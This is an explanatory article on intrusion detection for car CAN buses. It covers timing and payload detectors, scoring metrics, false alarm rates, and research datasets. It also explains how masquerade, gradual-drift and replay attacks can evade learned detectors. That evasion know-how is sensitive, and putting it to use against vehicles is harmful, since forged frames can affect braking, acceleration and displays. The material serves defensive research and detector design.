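# Attacks That Evade Learned Intrusion Detectors on the CAN Bus

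## The CAN bus and what its intrusion detectors measure

The Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, is the shared line on which a car's computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), exchange short messages. Each ECU controls one system, such as the engine, the brakes or the door locks, and the most complex vehicles have more than a hundred ECUs. Bosch released the CAN standard in 1986 to reduce the direct wiring between units. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, reports that CAN is now in all vehicles and is also used in industrial machinery, aircraft electronics and medical devices.

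CAN cannot check who sent a message, so someone who controls one ECU or attaches a device to the wires can send false values under another unit's identifier. Researchers have therefore built intrusion detection systems (IDSs), which monitor the traffic and raise an alarm when it departs from normal. Many of them learn what is normal from recordings of ordinary driving. Published attacks evade many of these learned detectors without changing the features they measure. A detector's robustness therefore depends primarily on what it takes as input.

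### Frames, identifiers and signals

A CAN message, called a frame, begins with a start bit and an identifier, the CAN ID, which is usually 11 bits long, or 29 in the extended version. A few control bits follow, then a payload of up to 8 bytes, a checksum, an acknowledgement slot and an end marker. No field identifies the sender or the recipient. Every unit on the bus receives every frame and uses the CAN ID to select the ones it needs.

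The CAN ID also determines which unit continues when two start transmitting at the same moment. Each sends its identifier bit by bit while reading the line. A 0 electrically overrides a 1, so a unit that sends a 1 and reads back a 0 stops and tries again later. The frame with the lower identifier therefore goes first. Because other frames have to wait, even strictly periodic messages arrive a little early or late, and a detector has to tolerate that variation.

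Most frames are periodic. ECUs repeatedly broadcast the vehicle's current state, usually at a fixed rate for each CAN ID. *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a control unit that sends engine speed, vehicle speed and the odometer reading together every 50 milliseconds, and the pedal angles under a separate CAN ID every 10 milliseconds. However, *CANova* (Nichelini, Pozzoli and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from a car with more than 80 CAN IDs and found some that were mostly regular but had short bursts or gaps, and some with no stable period.

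Each value in a payload is called a signal. Frames with the same CAN ID carry the same signals in the same positions. One frame might hold four wheel speeds of 16 bits each, which fill the 8 bytes. Another might hold two accelerator readings, a two-bit counter that goes up by one with every frame, and a four-bit checksum.

To anyone but the manufacturer, a payload is 64 bits of unknown meaning. Carmakers map bits to signals in a file called a DBC, which they treat as intellectual property and change from model to model. Verma and colleagues argue that most researchers turned to methods that don't require decoded signals because traffic is easy to record but this secrecy makes it hard to interpret. Of 30 detection papers up to 2018 that they tallied from two surveys, 14 used timing or frequency and only three used decoded signals. Researchers can partly get round the problem with algorithms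 that estimate where each signal begins and ends from how often each bit changes. These algorithms can separate a physical value from a counter or a checksum, but they can't tell whether that value is a steering angle or an oil temperature.

### No proof of the sender

By convention, each CAN ID belongs to one ECU, but nothing enforces this. The checksum in a frame protects against electrical noise and contains no secret, so an attacker can compute a valid one for a forged frame. CAN also has no encryption, and any unit on the bus can read all of the traffic.

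Both researchers and thieves have gained access to the bus. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) demonstrated remote control of some physical functions of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The recall that followed covered almost 1.5 million vehicles, according to the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*. Thieves have used physical access. Jalopnik's *Thieves Can Steal Modern Cars By Tapping Into A Headlight Wire* describes "CAN injection", in which forged messages make the car behave as though its key were present. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2023-29389* (2023) gives July 2022 as one date of its use in the wild.

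Replacing CAN would not obviously improve security. Serag and colleagues compared it with three newer in-vehicle networks and concluded that most of its security problems would carry over to them, because the causes are common to any single shared channel or to vehicles in general. Adding authentication to CAN requires expensive changes to the protocol, whereas a manufacturer can add intrusion detection to the existing network.

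### What a detector can measure

Timing is the easiest thing to measure. A timing-based detector, which many papers call "flow-based", records when frames with a given CAN ID arrive and ignores their contents. A fabrication attack adds false frames while the genuine ones continue, so the gaps between frames shrink. A suspension attack stops genuine frames from being sent, which leaves a gap. Simple rules catch both attacks, and one interval check that Nichelini and colleagues adopted from earlier work had scored 100% accuracy with no false positives against frames injected at two, five and ten times the normal rate.

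When they ran that check on their own recordings, it did produce false positives, mainly from the CAN IDs with irregular bursts. They loosened the rule for those CAN IDs by comparing each gap with the shortest one in normal traffic instead of the average, and by looking back over two frames so that one delayed frame would not trigger an alert. The false positives fell, and the check still caught injected frames every time. It also caught close to 100% of suspension attacks, provided that at least two frames went missing. This limit reflects a general tradeoff, since an attacker can also exploit any tolerance that a detector allows for normal traffic.

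Timing-based detectors can also use the order in which CAN IDs appear. Because each ID has its own timing, some sequences recur constantly and others never occur. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, tested a detector that stores short runs of consecutive CAN IDs from normal traffic and treats unfamiliar runs as suspicious. It is light enough to run on the small processors in a car. Detectors that use timing and order are also easier to transfer between car models than those that depend on payloads. However, they may miss a masquerade attack, in which false frames replace the genuine ones under the same CAN ID at the expected times (*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on CAN Intrusion Detection*, 2025).

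Payload-based detectors examine the data in each frame. The simplest ones count how many payload bits differ between one frame and the next, a number called the Hamming distance. They learn the normal range for each CAN ID during training and raise an alarm when the distance falls outside it. Random payloads tend to trigger the alarm. However, Nichelini and colleagues concede that a genuine payload that an attacker recorded earlier and sends again may well go undetected, because the bits change in the usual way.

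A detector that works with signals can also track each value over time, so it can detect when a speed jumps more within 10 milliseconds than it normally does. This requires the signal map or an estimate of it. Several detectors build a separate model for each CAN ID, which keeps the models manageable but limits each one to the data in that ID's frames.

Other detectors model relations between signals in different frames. When a car accelerates, its wheel speeds, engine speed and pedal position change together, so a false wheel speed may look normal by itself but contradict the other signals. CANet, a detector that several of these papers use for comparison, runs a small recurrent network for each CAN ID and merges their outputs into one description of the vehicle's state. This takes a lot of computation. *CANdito* (Longari, Nichelini and colleagues, 2022) reports that its implementation of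 CANet needed 2.5 milliseconds per frame on a laptop-class processor and graphics card, while frames in its recordings arrived every 0.4 milliseconds on average.

A detector can also measure electrical traits of the sender, which are not part of the message. Transmitters differ slightly in their voltages and clocks, and the detector can use these differences as a fingerprint of the ECU that sent a frame.

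Many detectors combine several of these inputs. *CANMentor* (2026), for example, lists CAN IDs, payloads, timestamps and inter-arrival times as features, and *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) places most machine-learning detectors in this hybrid group. A detector's list of inputs is more informative than the hybrid label. Nichelini and colleagues describe a two-stage hybrid whose neural network mostly uses the sequence and frequency of CAN IDs, plus one measure of entropy, and they doubt that it suits complex attacks on payloads.

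### From normal traffic to an alarm

A supervised detector is trained on examples that include labelled attacks, and it becomes good at recognising those attacks but not necessarily others. An unsupervised detector is trained only on normal traffic and flags departures from it, so in principle it can catch an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Most of the evasion problem concerns unsupervised detectors, which either predict the next values or reconstruct recent ones.

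Prediction is easiest to follow in the vector autoregressive model that forms one part of CANova. The model first rescales every signal in a frame to lie between 0 and 1, leaving out counters and checksums. It then predicts the next frame from the current one:

ŷₜ = v + A·yₜ₋₁

Here yₜ₋₁ is the list of signal values in the latest frame, v is a list of constants and A is a table of coefficients that training has fitted to normal driving. When the next frame arrives, the detector subtracts the real values from the predicted ones to get an error e, and turns the error into an anomaly score:

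s = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

The terms μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the errors on clean traffic. They weight each error by how unusual it is, so a 2% error on a signal that the model normally predicts almost perfectly counts for more than the same error on a noisy signal.

CANdito, the detector of Longari and colleagues, reconstructs its input instead. It passes 40 consecutive frames with the same CAN ID through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a compact internal summary and then rebuilds the input from that summary. Because the network is trained on normal driving, it rebuilds normal sequences well and should do worse on sequences with patterns absent from the training data. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt signals, so large errors dominate. A value that is off by half of its range adds 0.25 to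 the score, while one that is off by a tenth adds 0.01.

Collecting 40 frames takes 0.4 seconds for a CAN ID that repeats every 10 milliseconds, and 40 seconds for one that repeats every second. A longer window helps detect patterns that unfold slowly, but it delays the alarm.

Both designs end with a threshold. The designers run the trained model on clean traffic that it has not seen and set the threshold at the 99.99th percentile of the scores, so one normal score in 10,000 lies above it. The detector only compares the size of an error with the errors that normal driving produced, so a false value raises no alarm if its error is small enough.

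### Scoring a detector

Tests of a detector count four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an attack that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is normal traffic that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is normal traffic that it lets pass. Papers build the following measures from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of attack traffic that the detector flags |
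| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of normal traffic that the detector flags |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of recall and precision |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + TN / (TN + FP)) / 2 | Average of the success rates on attack and normal traffic |
| MCC | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | Correlation between alarms and attacks: 1 is perfect, 0 is chance |

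MCC stands for Matthews correlation coefficient. Researchers use so many measures because attack and normal traffic rarely come in equal amounts, and some measures mislead when the amounts differ. A detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate if 99% of the traffic is normal. F1 can mislead when most of the traffic is attacks, because it leaves out true negatives. In Koltai and colleagues' tests, a detector based on association rules had an F1 of 80% on one public dataset, but its balanced accuracy was 50% and its MCC was zero. A detector that flagged everything would get the same three scores if about two thirds of the test items contained attacks.

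Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. CANdito had nearly the same false positive rate on a test set of masquerade attacks (2.7%) as on one of injected frames (2.8%), but its published scores imply a precision of about 92% on the first and only 26% on the second. Recall also differed (91% against 69%), but most of the gap in precision comes from the share of windows that contained attacks, which the scores imply was about 26% in the masquerade set and 1.4% in the injection set. That share is far smaller still in a car on the road, so a manufacturer can infer very little about how many alarms in service would be real from precision on a test set full of attacks.

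### False alarms

The CAN bus carries so much traffic that even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. In the recordings used for CANdito, a frame arrived every 0.4 milliseconds on average across all CAN IDs. At 2,500 frames a second, a detector that judges windows of 40 frames processes 62.5 windows a second, or 225,000 an hour. A threshold at the 99.99th percentile should give a false positive rate of 0.01%, which produces about 22 false alarms an hour. A detector that judged every frame separately at the same rate would make 9 million decisions an hour and raise 900 false alarms.

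Across all CAN IDs, CANdito's measured false positive rate was between 2.3% and 2.9%, depending on the test set, which is more than 200 times the intended 0.01%. At 225,000 windows an hour, that is over 5,000 false alarms, or more than one a second. The designers set the threshold from a percentile measured on one drive, and another drive in the same car can differ from it. A single CAN ID accounted for 18% of the false positives because some of its bits changed in the test recording after staying fixed throughout the training data. Longari and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, since problems with a few CAN IDs are easier to fix than a general fault. But even a perfect fix would still leave 22 false alarms an hour, the intended rate.

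Nobody would keep such a system switched on. Nichelini and colleagues write that a detector is usable in a real vehicle only if it is not "more of an annoyance than a solution". With this volume of traffic, a detector could produce only about four false positives in every billion windows to keep to one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving. Requiring several alarms in a row, or leaving the simple attacks to timing rules, would loosen that limit somewhat, but mostly the designer has to raise the threshold.

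Raising the threshold lowers recall. CANdito's predecessor, CANnolo, had a false positive rate of 1.5% on the masquerade test, a little over half of CANdito's, but it flagged only 64% of the attack windows, compared with CANdito's 91%. The two networks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, but Longari and colleagues attribute the performance difference to how each system sets it.

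A high threshold mainly lets through subtle attacks. The threshold has to be above the largest errors that legitimate traffic causes, such as those from a sudden stop or a wheel slipping on ice. A false value that differs from the model's prediction by less than that raises no alarm. Wild values produce errors far above any in normal driving, so a detector will catch them at almost any threshold.

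## Masquerade attacks: false messages at the expected times

In a masquerade attack, false frames replace the genuine ones under the same CAN ID and on the same schedule. The attacker either silences the genuine sender and transmits in its place, or controls the genuine sender and makes it transmit the false frames. A timing-based detector can only respond to frames that arrive at the wrong time or under an unexpected CAN ID, so it misses the attack even when the values in the frames are wildly implausible.

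This definition covers absurd values as well as plausible ones. In *TTIDS*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2022) use a narrower definition, in which the payload also stays consistent with earlier traffic, and conclude that neither timing-based nor machine-learning detectors can properly detect a masquerade. For detectors that read payloads, that conclusion depends on the narrower definition, because an attacker who sends frames on time may still send a value that no car would produce.

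### Why the genuine frames have to stop

In a fabrication attack the genuine sender keeps transmitting, so the receiving ECU gets contradictory values under one CAN ID. Cars respond to this differently. Verma and colleagues recount that Miller and Valasek made a Toyota Prius brake by flooding the bus with false collision-prevention messages. The Jeep Cherokee's brake unit switched collision prevention off when it received contradictory messages, so Miller and Valasek had to stop the genuine messages first.

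This kind of masquerade combines a suspension attack with a fabrication attack, and each hides the timing evidence of the other. The false frames fill the gap that the suspension would leave, and removing the genuine frames prevents the excess traffic that fabrication alone would cause.

| Attack | Genuine frames | False frames | Gaps between frames with the attacked CAN ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Continue | Added to the genuine ones | Shorter |
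| Suspension | Stop | None | Longer, or no further frames |
| Masquerade | Absent | One for each expected genuine frame | Unchanged if the imitation is exact |

### Weak and strong attackers

Cho and Shin named the three attacks in *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (2016), where they also distinguished two kinds of attacker. A weak attacker can stop an ECU from transmitting but cannot make it send anything, while a strong attacker has full control of an ECU and can send false frames from it. A masquerade in their sense requires weak control of the genuine sender and strong control of another ECU. The second ECU need not be part of the car, since Verma and colleagues count a device plugged into the diagnostic port as a fully controlled ECU.

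Nichelini and colleagues define "weak" and "strong" attackers differently. Their weak attacker can send frames but cannot silence the target, and their strong attacker can do both. The other paper's weak attacker can only stop frames, so a claim that a detector handles weak attackers means little unless the reader knows which definition applies. Nichelini and colleagues also count control of the genuine sender as a way to carry out a masquerade, which matters a great deal for detection.

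### The argument against timing-based detection

A timing-based detector uses only arrival times and CAN IDs. A perfect masquerade changes neither, so it doesn't change the detector's output.

In symbols, the detector computes a score

s = f((t₁, id₁), (t₂, id₂), …)

where tᵢ is the arrival time of frame i and idᵢ is its CAN ID. If an attack changes only payloads, every pair stays the same and so does s, whatever function f the designer has chosen or trained. A larger neural network or more training data cannot help.

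Arrival times vary even in normal traffic, so false frames don't have to match them exactly. If the false frames' arrival times vary in the same way as those of genuine frames, a detector that uses only timing flags masquerade traffic as often as normal traffic. Its recall then equals its false positive rate, and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Verma and colleagues call an attack "timing-opaque" if it preserves the normal timing and mix of CAN IDs, and "timing-transparent" if a timing-based method could in principle detect it. Fabrication and suspension attacks are timing-transparent, while masquerades are the main example of timing-opaque attacks.

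A timing-based detector, by definition, judges messages only by when they arrive, so it would miss a masquerade that kept the genuine timing. That a masquerade does so is an idealisation, and the evidence for it comes from a small number of cars. Lee and colleagues carried out masquerades on two real vehicles and found no significant difference between the gaps separating false frames and those separating genuine ones. They inferred that timing-based detectors would miss the attack, but they report no test of such a detector on their recordings.

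### Where the imitation can fail

Nichelini and colleagues point out that silencing an ECU removes every CAN ID it sends, not just the one under attack. If an attacker silences the control unit described earlier and replaces only its engine-speed frames, the pedal frames it sent every 10 milliseconds disappear. An interval check that needs two missing frames would detect this within about 30 milliseconds.

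Nichelini and colleagues conclude that this form of masquerade requires full knowledge of the unit's messages and precise control over the replacements. They also cite a demonstration by Miller and Valasek as proof that it is possible. Missing CAN IDs therefore expose a careless or poorly informed attacker, but a manufacturer cannot assume an attacker will be either.

Frames under the attacked CAN ID may also be slightly mistimed, because the attacking ECU runs on its own clock. Cho and Shin built a detector that tells ECUs apart by small differences between their clocks. An interval check can also detect the changeover if the false frames start late or briefly overlap with the genuine ones.

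These clues all arise because a second unit has taken over from the first, so they are absent when the attacker controls the genuine sender. That unit still sends its other CAN IDs, keeps its own clock and never stops transmitting. The timing argument therefore holds almost exactly against such an attacker.

### When a silenced unit returns

All the silenced ECUs that Lee and colleagues examined started transmitting again by themselves once the attacker stopped suppressing them, and their detector, TTIDS, makes use of this. It monitors the bus for signs that an ECU has been cut off, then estimates when that ECU will resume. Any frame that appears under one of its CAN IDs before then must come from another sender, so TTIDS flags it regardless of its payload or how well it is timed.

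The estimate depends on the ECU. Some units restart their sending schedule when they return, some continue it from the point where it stopped, and others keep it running in the background. For a unit of the last type, the first genuine frame is due at

t_new = t_last + nT

where t_last is the time of the last frame before the silence, T is the normal interval between frames, and n is the smallest whole number that puts the result after the unit's recovery. Lee and colleagues had no manufacturer's data on these properties, so they worked them out from the traffic of each ECU. They also needed a map of which ECU sends which CAN IDs. A carmaker would have both already, but an outside supplier would have to repeat the work for every model.

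In the tests on the two cars, TTIDS missed 0.213% of the false frames, a recall of about 99.8%, and wrongly flagged 0.027% of the genuine ones. (The paper calls the missed frames false positives and the wrongly flagged ones false negatives, because it treats "normal" as the positive result.) The 0.027% rate was measured during attacks and is a poor basis for estimating false alarms on the road, because TTIDS flags frames only while it registers an ECU as silent, which should be rare in ordinary driving. If the rate did apply to all traffic, at 9 million frames an hour, it would mean about 2,400 false alarms an hour.

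Longari, Galletti and colleagues took a similar approach in *CANter* (2025), using a separate device that reads the bus bit by bit. Most detectors receive data through a standard CAN controller, which doesn't pass on the individual bits, so they miss some of the evidence that a unit has been cut off. CANter caught every attack in nine test configurations, each repeated 50 times, with no false positives. These were bench tests with a single published method of silencing a unit, so they show that the principle works but not how it would perform in a car or against other methods.

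Neither result refutes the timing argument, because both systems use more than arrival times and CAN IDs. They detect the silencing of the genuine sender, which does not occur if the attacker controls that sender.

### A detector based on the order of CAN IDs

One of the two models in *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) uses only the order of CAN IDs. It encodes the IDs of 100 consecutive frames as 12 bits each, forming a 1,200-bit grid. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic reconstructs the grid, and the detector counts the bits that differ from the original. The alarm threshold for a Hyundai Sonata was 73 bits, the lowest value that produced no false alarms on a set of normal recordings.

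They then tested the model on attacks that were absent from its training data. On the Sonata, its recall was 99.3% for flooding, 99.5% for frames with random IDs and contents, and 94.2% for false frames aimed at particular CAN IDs. The designers attribute the lower figure to how closely these last attacks resemble normal traffic. All three attacks add frames to the bus, and none is a masquerade.

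The designers write that the model may miss attacks that change only the payload and preserve a normal sequence of IDs, which is what the timing argument predicts. The model might detect a masquerade that left some of the silenced unit's CAN IDs unsent, because that would alter the sequence, but the paper contains no such test.

The second model in the paper also reads payloads. It examines each frame separately and learns from labelled attacks, so it can recognise false payloads that resemble those in its training data. Either model can trigger an alert on its own. The designers acknowledge that the two models together may still miss an unfamiliar kind of attack that changes only the payload.

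### The OTIDS "impersonation" attack

Few recordings of masquerades have been available for testing detectors. Koltai and colleagues cite a review of 42 detection methods, of which 86% addressed fabrication attacks and only 7% addressed masquerades. Researchers have since studied masquerades more, but some of the data labeled as masquerades is doubtful.

A Korean laboratory recorded the OTIDS dataset on a Kia Soul and released it in 2017. The dataset includes an "impersonation" attack, which the laboratory describes as a masquerade. The laboratory had built a detector that requests a message from an ECU and times the reply, because it expected an ECU under an attacker's control to answer with an unusual delay.

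Verma and colleagues examined the recording and found that the genuine unit did not seem to have stopped transmitting. The only false frames appeared to be forged replies to the detector's requests. The attack is a fabrication because genuine and false frames are on the bus together. Verma and colleagues allow that they may have misunderstood the documentation, which has other problems. For example, it says the attack starts at about 250 seconds, but their analysis suggests that the attack runs through the entire recording. Koltai and colleagues classify the attack the same way, but they rely on this analysis.

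In published results, a timing-based detector may raise an alarm on the recording labelled "impersonation" without detecting a masquerade. It may be reacting only to the extra frames, or to the requests and replies, which slightly disturb the timing of the other traffic.

### The ROAD dataset

Verma and colleagues built the ROAD (Real ORNL Automotive Dynamometer) dataset partly to provide better masquerades. They recorded it at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) using one car, a mid-2010s model they do not identify. During every attack, the car ran on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The dataset has 12 recordings of normal traffic, about three hours in total, and 33 recordings of attacks, about half an hour in total.

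Five attacks target particular signals. The researchers confirmed that each had a physical effect on the car.

| Attack | False content | Effect | Recordings of each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated signal | Four very different wheel speeds | The accelerator stops working | 3 |
| Maximum speedometer | Highest possible value | The speedometer shows its maximum | 3 |
| Maximum coolant temperature | Highest possible value | A warning light comes on | 1 |
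| Reverse light off | "Off" while the car is in reverse | The lights do not match the gear | 3 |
| Reverse light on | "On" while the car is in drive | The lights do not match the gear | 3 |

Each of the 13 recordings exists in two versions, a fabrication and a masquerade. The fabrications are real attacks in which the researchers sent one false frame directly after each genuine one, far fewer than in the flooding attacks of older datasets. To produce the masquerades, they deleted the genuine frames with the attacked CAN ID from the recordings. This deletion is the only artificial change, since the remaining frames were all on the bus in that order and the effect on the car was real.

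The deletion has a useful effect on the timing. Suppose that genuine frame k arrived at time gₖ and the false frame followed after a short delay dₖ. Once the genuine frames are gone, the gap between two neighbouring false frames is

(gₖ₊₁ − gₖ) + (dₖ₊₁ − dₖ)

If the delay is steady, the second bracket is close to zero and the false frames keep the genuine sender's timing. In a real masquerade by a second unit, the frames would follow the attacker's clock instead. The ROAD masquerades are therefore close to the perfect imitation assumed in the timing argument, and may be harder for a timing-based detector to catch than many real attacks.

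ROAD's masquerade captures are unrealistic in other respects. The researchers deleted only the genuine frames with the attacked ID, so the genuine sender's other messages continue as normal. Because no ECU falls silent or returns, ROAD cannot be used to test a detector like TTIDS. The other ECUs received both the genuine and the false frames during the recording, and any reaction to the conflicting frames is still in the traffic.

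Another seven attack recordings have no masquerade version. Three contain random frames. The other four show an "accelerator attack", in which the car speeds up to a fixed speed and holds it regardless of the pedal. The researchers recorded only the state after the exploit, in which the car's own ECUs send all the frames. The timing is undisturbed, so this attack is timing-opaque even though nobody has replaced a sender.

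All the recordings are available as raw frames. Verma and colleagues also provide decoded signals, extracted with an algorithm, for the normal traffic, the masquerades and the accelerator attacks. They left out the fabrications because those can be detected by timing alone. The decoded signals have no names or units.

To hide the car's identity, the researchers replaced the dataset's CAN IDs with others that do not preserve the order of priority, so a detector that depends on priorities cannot use the data properly. They also substituted filler for some constant, irregular or very infrequent messages. The timestamps are accurate only to 100 microseconds, which may be too coarse for a detector that relies on very fine timing, and the dataset has no voltage measurements. The labels give the start and end of each attack but do not mark individual frames.

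Recording on a dynamometer is another limit. Ten of the 12 normal recordings were also made on it, and Koltai and colleagues note that a controlled test site leaves out the external conditions of real driving. Because the dataset covers only one car, it also cannot be used to test whether a detector works on another model.

Researchers have nevertheless used ROAD widely to compare detectors, according to *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data*, the later journal version of the paper. When Verma and colleagues released ROAD in 2020, no public dataset contained a masquerade carried out on a real vehicle. Lee and colleagues published such a dataset in 2022, but Koltai and colleagues' 2026 comparison of seven datasets includes ROAD and not the newer recordings.

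Most of the ROAD masquerades are fairly conspicuous to detectors that read payloads. The wheel speeds and the speedometer reading jump when the attack begins, and Verma and colleagues expected a model of how each signal normally changes to detect the masquerades. They considered the masquerades in SynCAN, a synthetic dataset from Bosch, subtler. Some of those move a signal slowly from its real value to a false one, and others repeat values from earlier normal traffic.

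## Gradual value changes and replayed payloads

The two subtler masquerade attacks in SynCAN, which slowly change a signal's value or replay earlier values, avoid the extreme values and unfamiliar bit patterns that payload-based detectors catch most easily. A detector can still find evidence of these attacks in the payloads, but it usually has to compare several frames, and often several signals.

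### Small steps towards a false value

*CANet* (Hanselmann, Dormann and colleagues, 2019) calls the gradual-change attack "continuous change", and *CANdito* (Longari and colleagues) calls it "seamless change". The attacker overwrites a signal so that it drifts slowly from its true value towards a chosen one, hoping that small, realistic changes will not raise an alarm. Nichelini and colleagues point out that this takes more knowledge than sending random payloads, because the attacker has to know where the signal lies in the payload and what it means.

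Hanselmann and colleagues use the term "plateau attacks" for two simpler manipulations that hold a signal at one constant value. In a jump, the signal changes abruptly to a false value and stays there, as in ROAD's speedometer attack. In a freeze, the signal keeps the value it had when the attack began while the true value continues to change. Hanselmann and colleagues tested only jumps within a signal's usual range. They considered larger jumps obvious, since a car cannot go from 20 to 100 km/h in 10 milliseconds.

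A gradual change keeps a signal's values and step sizes within their usual ranges but disturbs its trend. If the displayed speed rises while the car isn't accelerating, it stops matching the wheel speeds, the engine speed and other signals that normally change with it. The mismatch is tiny at first and grows with every frame. CANet raised an alarm only once the false value was far enough from the true one, so even a good detector misses the first frames.

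### A worked example

Suppose that a car is travelling at a steady 60 km/h. An attacker replaces the frames that carry the displayed speed, and the value drifts from 60 to 90 km/h over 25 frames, or 1.2 km/h per frame. The wheel speeds travel in other frames and remain correct. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The car runs two tests on the displayed speed. The first raises an alarm if the speed changes by more than 3 km/h from one frame to the next. The second raises an alarm if the displayed speed differs from the wheel speeds by more than 5 km/h, a margin that allows for rounding, worn tyres and a little wheel slip.

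| False frame | Displayed speed (km/h) | Change since the last frame | Gap from the wheel speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 64.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 66.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 90.0 | 1.2 | 30.0 |

The step test stays silent throughout. The gap test raises an alarm at the fifth frame, when the display shows 66 km/h.

If each step has size d, the gap after k frames is k·d. The step test compares only d with its limit, so its result is the same at every frame, however far the value has drifted. The gap test raises an alarm at the first frame where k·d exceeds its limit, b. A slower drift delays the alarm but does not let the value drift any further before the alarm is raised. The designer can therefore choose b based on how large an error the car can tolerate.

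A detector that predicts each frame from the previous one has much the same weakness as the step test. CANova's vector autoregressive model predicts the next frame from the latest values received. During a drift those values are already false, so the prediction error stays at about one step instead of growing with the gap between the false and true values. The model can still catch the drift if the signal normally changes by much less than 1.2 km/h per frame, or if other signals in the same frame contradict it.

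An autoencoder such as CANdito examines a whole window of frames, but it sums squared errors, so a gradual drift scores lower than an immediate jump to the same value. If the network reconstructed the true speed of 60 km/h perfectly, a drift to 90 km/h would produce errors of 1.2, 2.4 and so on up to 30 km/h. The sum of their squares would be about 35% of the sum for an immediate jump to 90 km/h that lasted equally long. The real difference also depends on how closely the network reproduces the false values, since they are part of its input.

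The interval between frames also affects how the drift can be detected. If frames arrive every 10 milliseconds, the drift lasts a quarter of a second, and the displayed speed implies an acceleration of more than three times gravity. Checking how much the displayed speed changes over a quarter of a second would catch the drift without using the wheel speeds. If frames arrive every 100 milliseconds, the drift takes 2.5 seconds and implies an acceleration of 3.3 m/s², which a powerful car can achieve. The displayed speed then looks normal on its own, and only comparing it with other data can expose the drift.

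The example also shows that recall can be below 100% even when a detector catches every attack. The gap test flags frames 5 to 25, or 21 of the 25 false frames, so its recall is 84%. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the share of attacks in which the detector flagged at least a given percentage of the attack period.

### Adding up small errors

The gap test has a blind spot. If the displayed speed were wrong by a constant 4 km/h, the test would never raise an alarm. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this by adding up small errors over time:

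Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + |yₖ − ŷₖ| − b)

Here yₖ is the value received in frame k, ŷₖ is the value the detector predicts, and b is an allowance for normal error. The sum starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. With an allowance of 2 km/h and a threshold of 10, a constant error of 4 adds 2 to the sum each frame and triggers an alarm at the sixth frame. The drift from 60 to 90 also triggers an alarm at the sixth frame, when the sum reaches 14.

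In *Control System Level Intrusion Detection on J1939 Heavy-Duty Vehicle Buses*, Jichici, Berdich and colleagues tested this method on a simulated truck. Heavy vehicles often use J1939, a set of standards on top of CAN that specifies which signals each frame carries, so a detector's designer doesn't have to work out what the payloads mean. The detector predicted the vehicle's speed from the speed of a rotating shaft, and the distance travelled from the vehicle's speed. The researchers had no physical model for engine speed and torque, so they built tables that estimated both mainly from acceleration and gear.

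Their attacks included a "bias attack", which adds a small constant offset, and a "geometric attack", in which the offset starts very small and grows faster and faster. They first tried three standard classifiers (nearest neighbours, a decision tree and a random forest) on engine speed. All three missed more than 98% of the false frames in both attacks. The classifiers' accuracy was still between 75% and 83% because most frames were genuine.

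The cumulative sum did far better. Its accuracy and precision were close to 100% for vehicle speed and distance. For engine speed and torque, accuracy was between 94% and 99%, and the detector missed up to 20% of the false frames. In a second simulation of more than an hour, it missed at most 5%, except when the attacker sent random values. Almost all false alarms occurred during gear changes, where the tables were inaccurate.

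The comparison suggests that an independent estimate of the true value is more useful than a classifier trained on very little data. It doesn't show that learned detectors in general miss slow drifts, because these classifiers trained on only about 200 frames, a fifth of a 100-second recording, and had no physical prediction to compare the engine speed with. Frames were also falsified at random, so genuine and false values were mixed, which would not happen in a full masquerade.

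The researchers deliberately made the attacks larger than the detector's thresholds of 2 km/h for vehicle speed and 150 rpm for engine speed. They argue that an attacker who stayed below those limits would have almost no effect, since an error of 2 km/h would hardly mislead a driver. This argument is convincing for a dashboard display. For a signal that directly controls the brakes or steering, a manufacturer would have to establish separately how small an error must be to be harmless.

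### Payloads that were once real

In a masquerade replay, the attacker replaces genuine frames with payloads recorded earlier under the same CAN ID. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* by overwriting the contents of 25 frames with an earlier sequence and leaving the arrival times unchanged.

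Injected replay also uses recorded payloads, but the genuine frames continue, so it is a fabrication attack. The extra frames and the mix of old and current values are evidence that a masquerade replay does not leave.

Papers often use "replay" for both injected and masquerade replays. *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025), which describes the truck maker Scania's experience, defines replay as capturing messages and retransmitting them later, which covers both. It adds that replay is often harder to detect because the messages are unaltered. By contrast, Koltai and colleagues count replay as a kind of fabrication, so they expect their detector, which is based on the order of CAN IDs, to catch it. The replays in the DAGA dataset are also all injected, so a high score on them is no evidence that a detector can catch a masquerade replay.

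The "playback" attack in SynCAN overwrites only one signal with its own earlier values, so the replayed signal may be inconsistent with others in the same frame. A masquerade replay instead copies the whole payload, so its signals are consistent with one another because they all come from the same moment.

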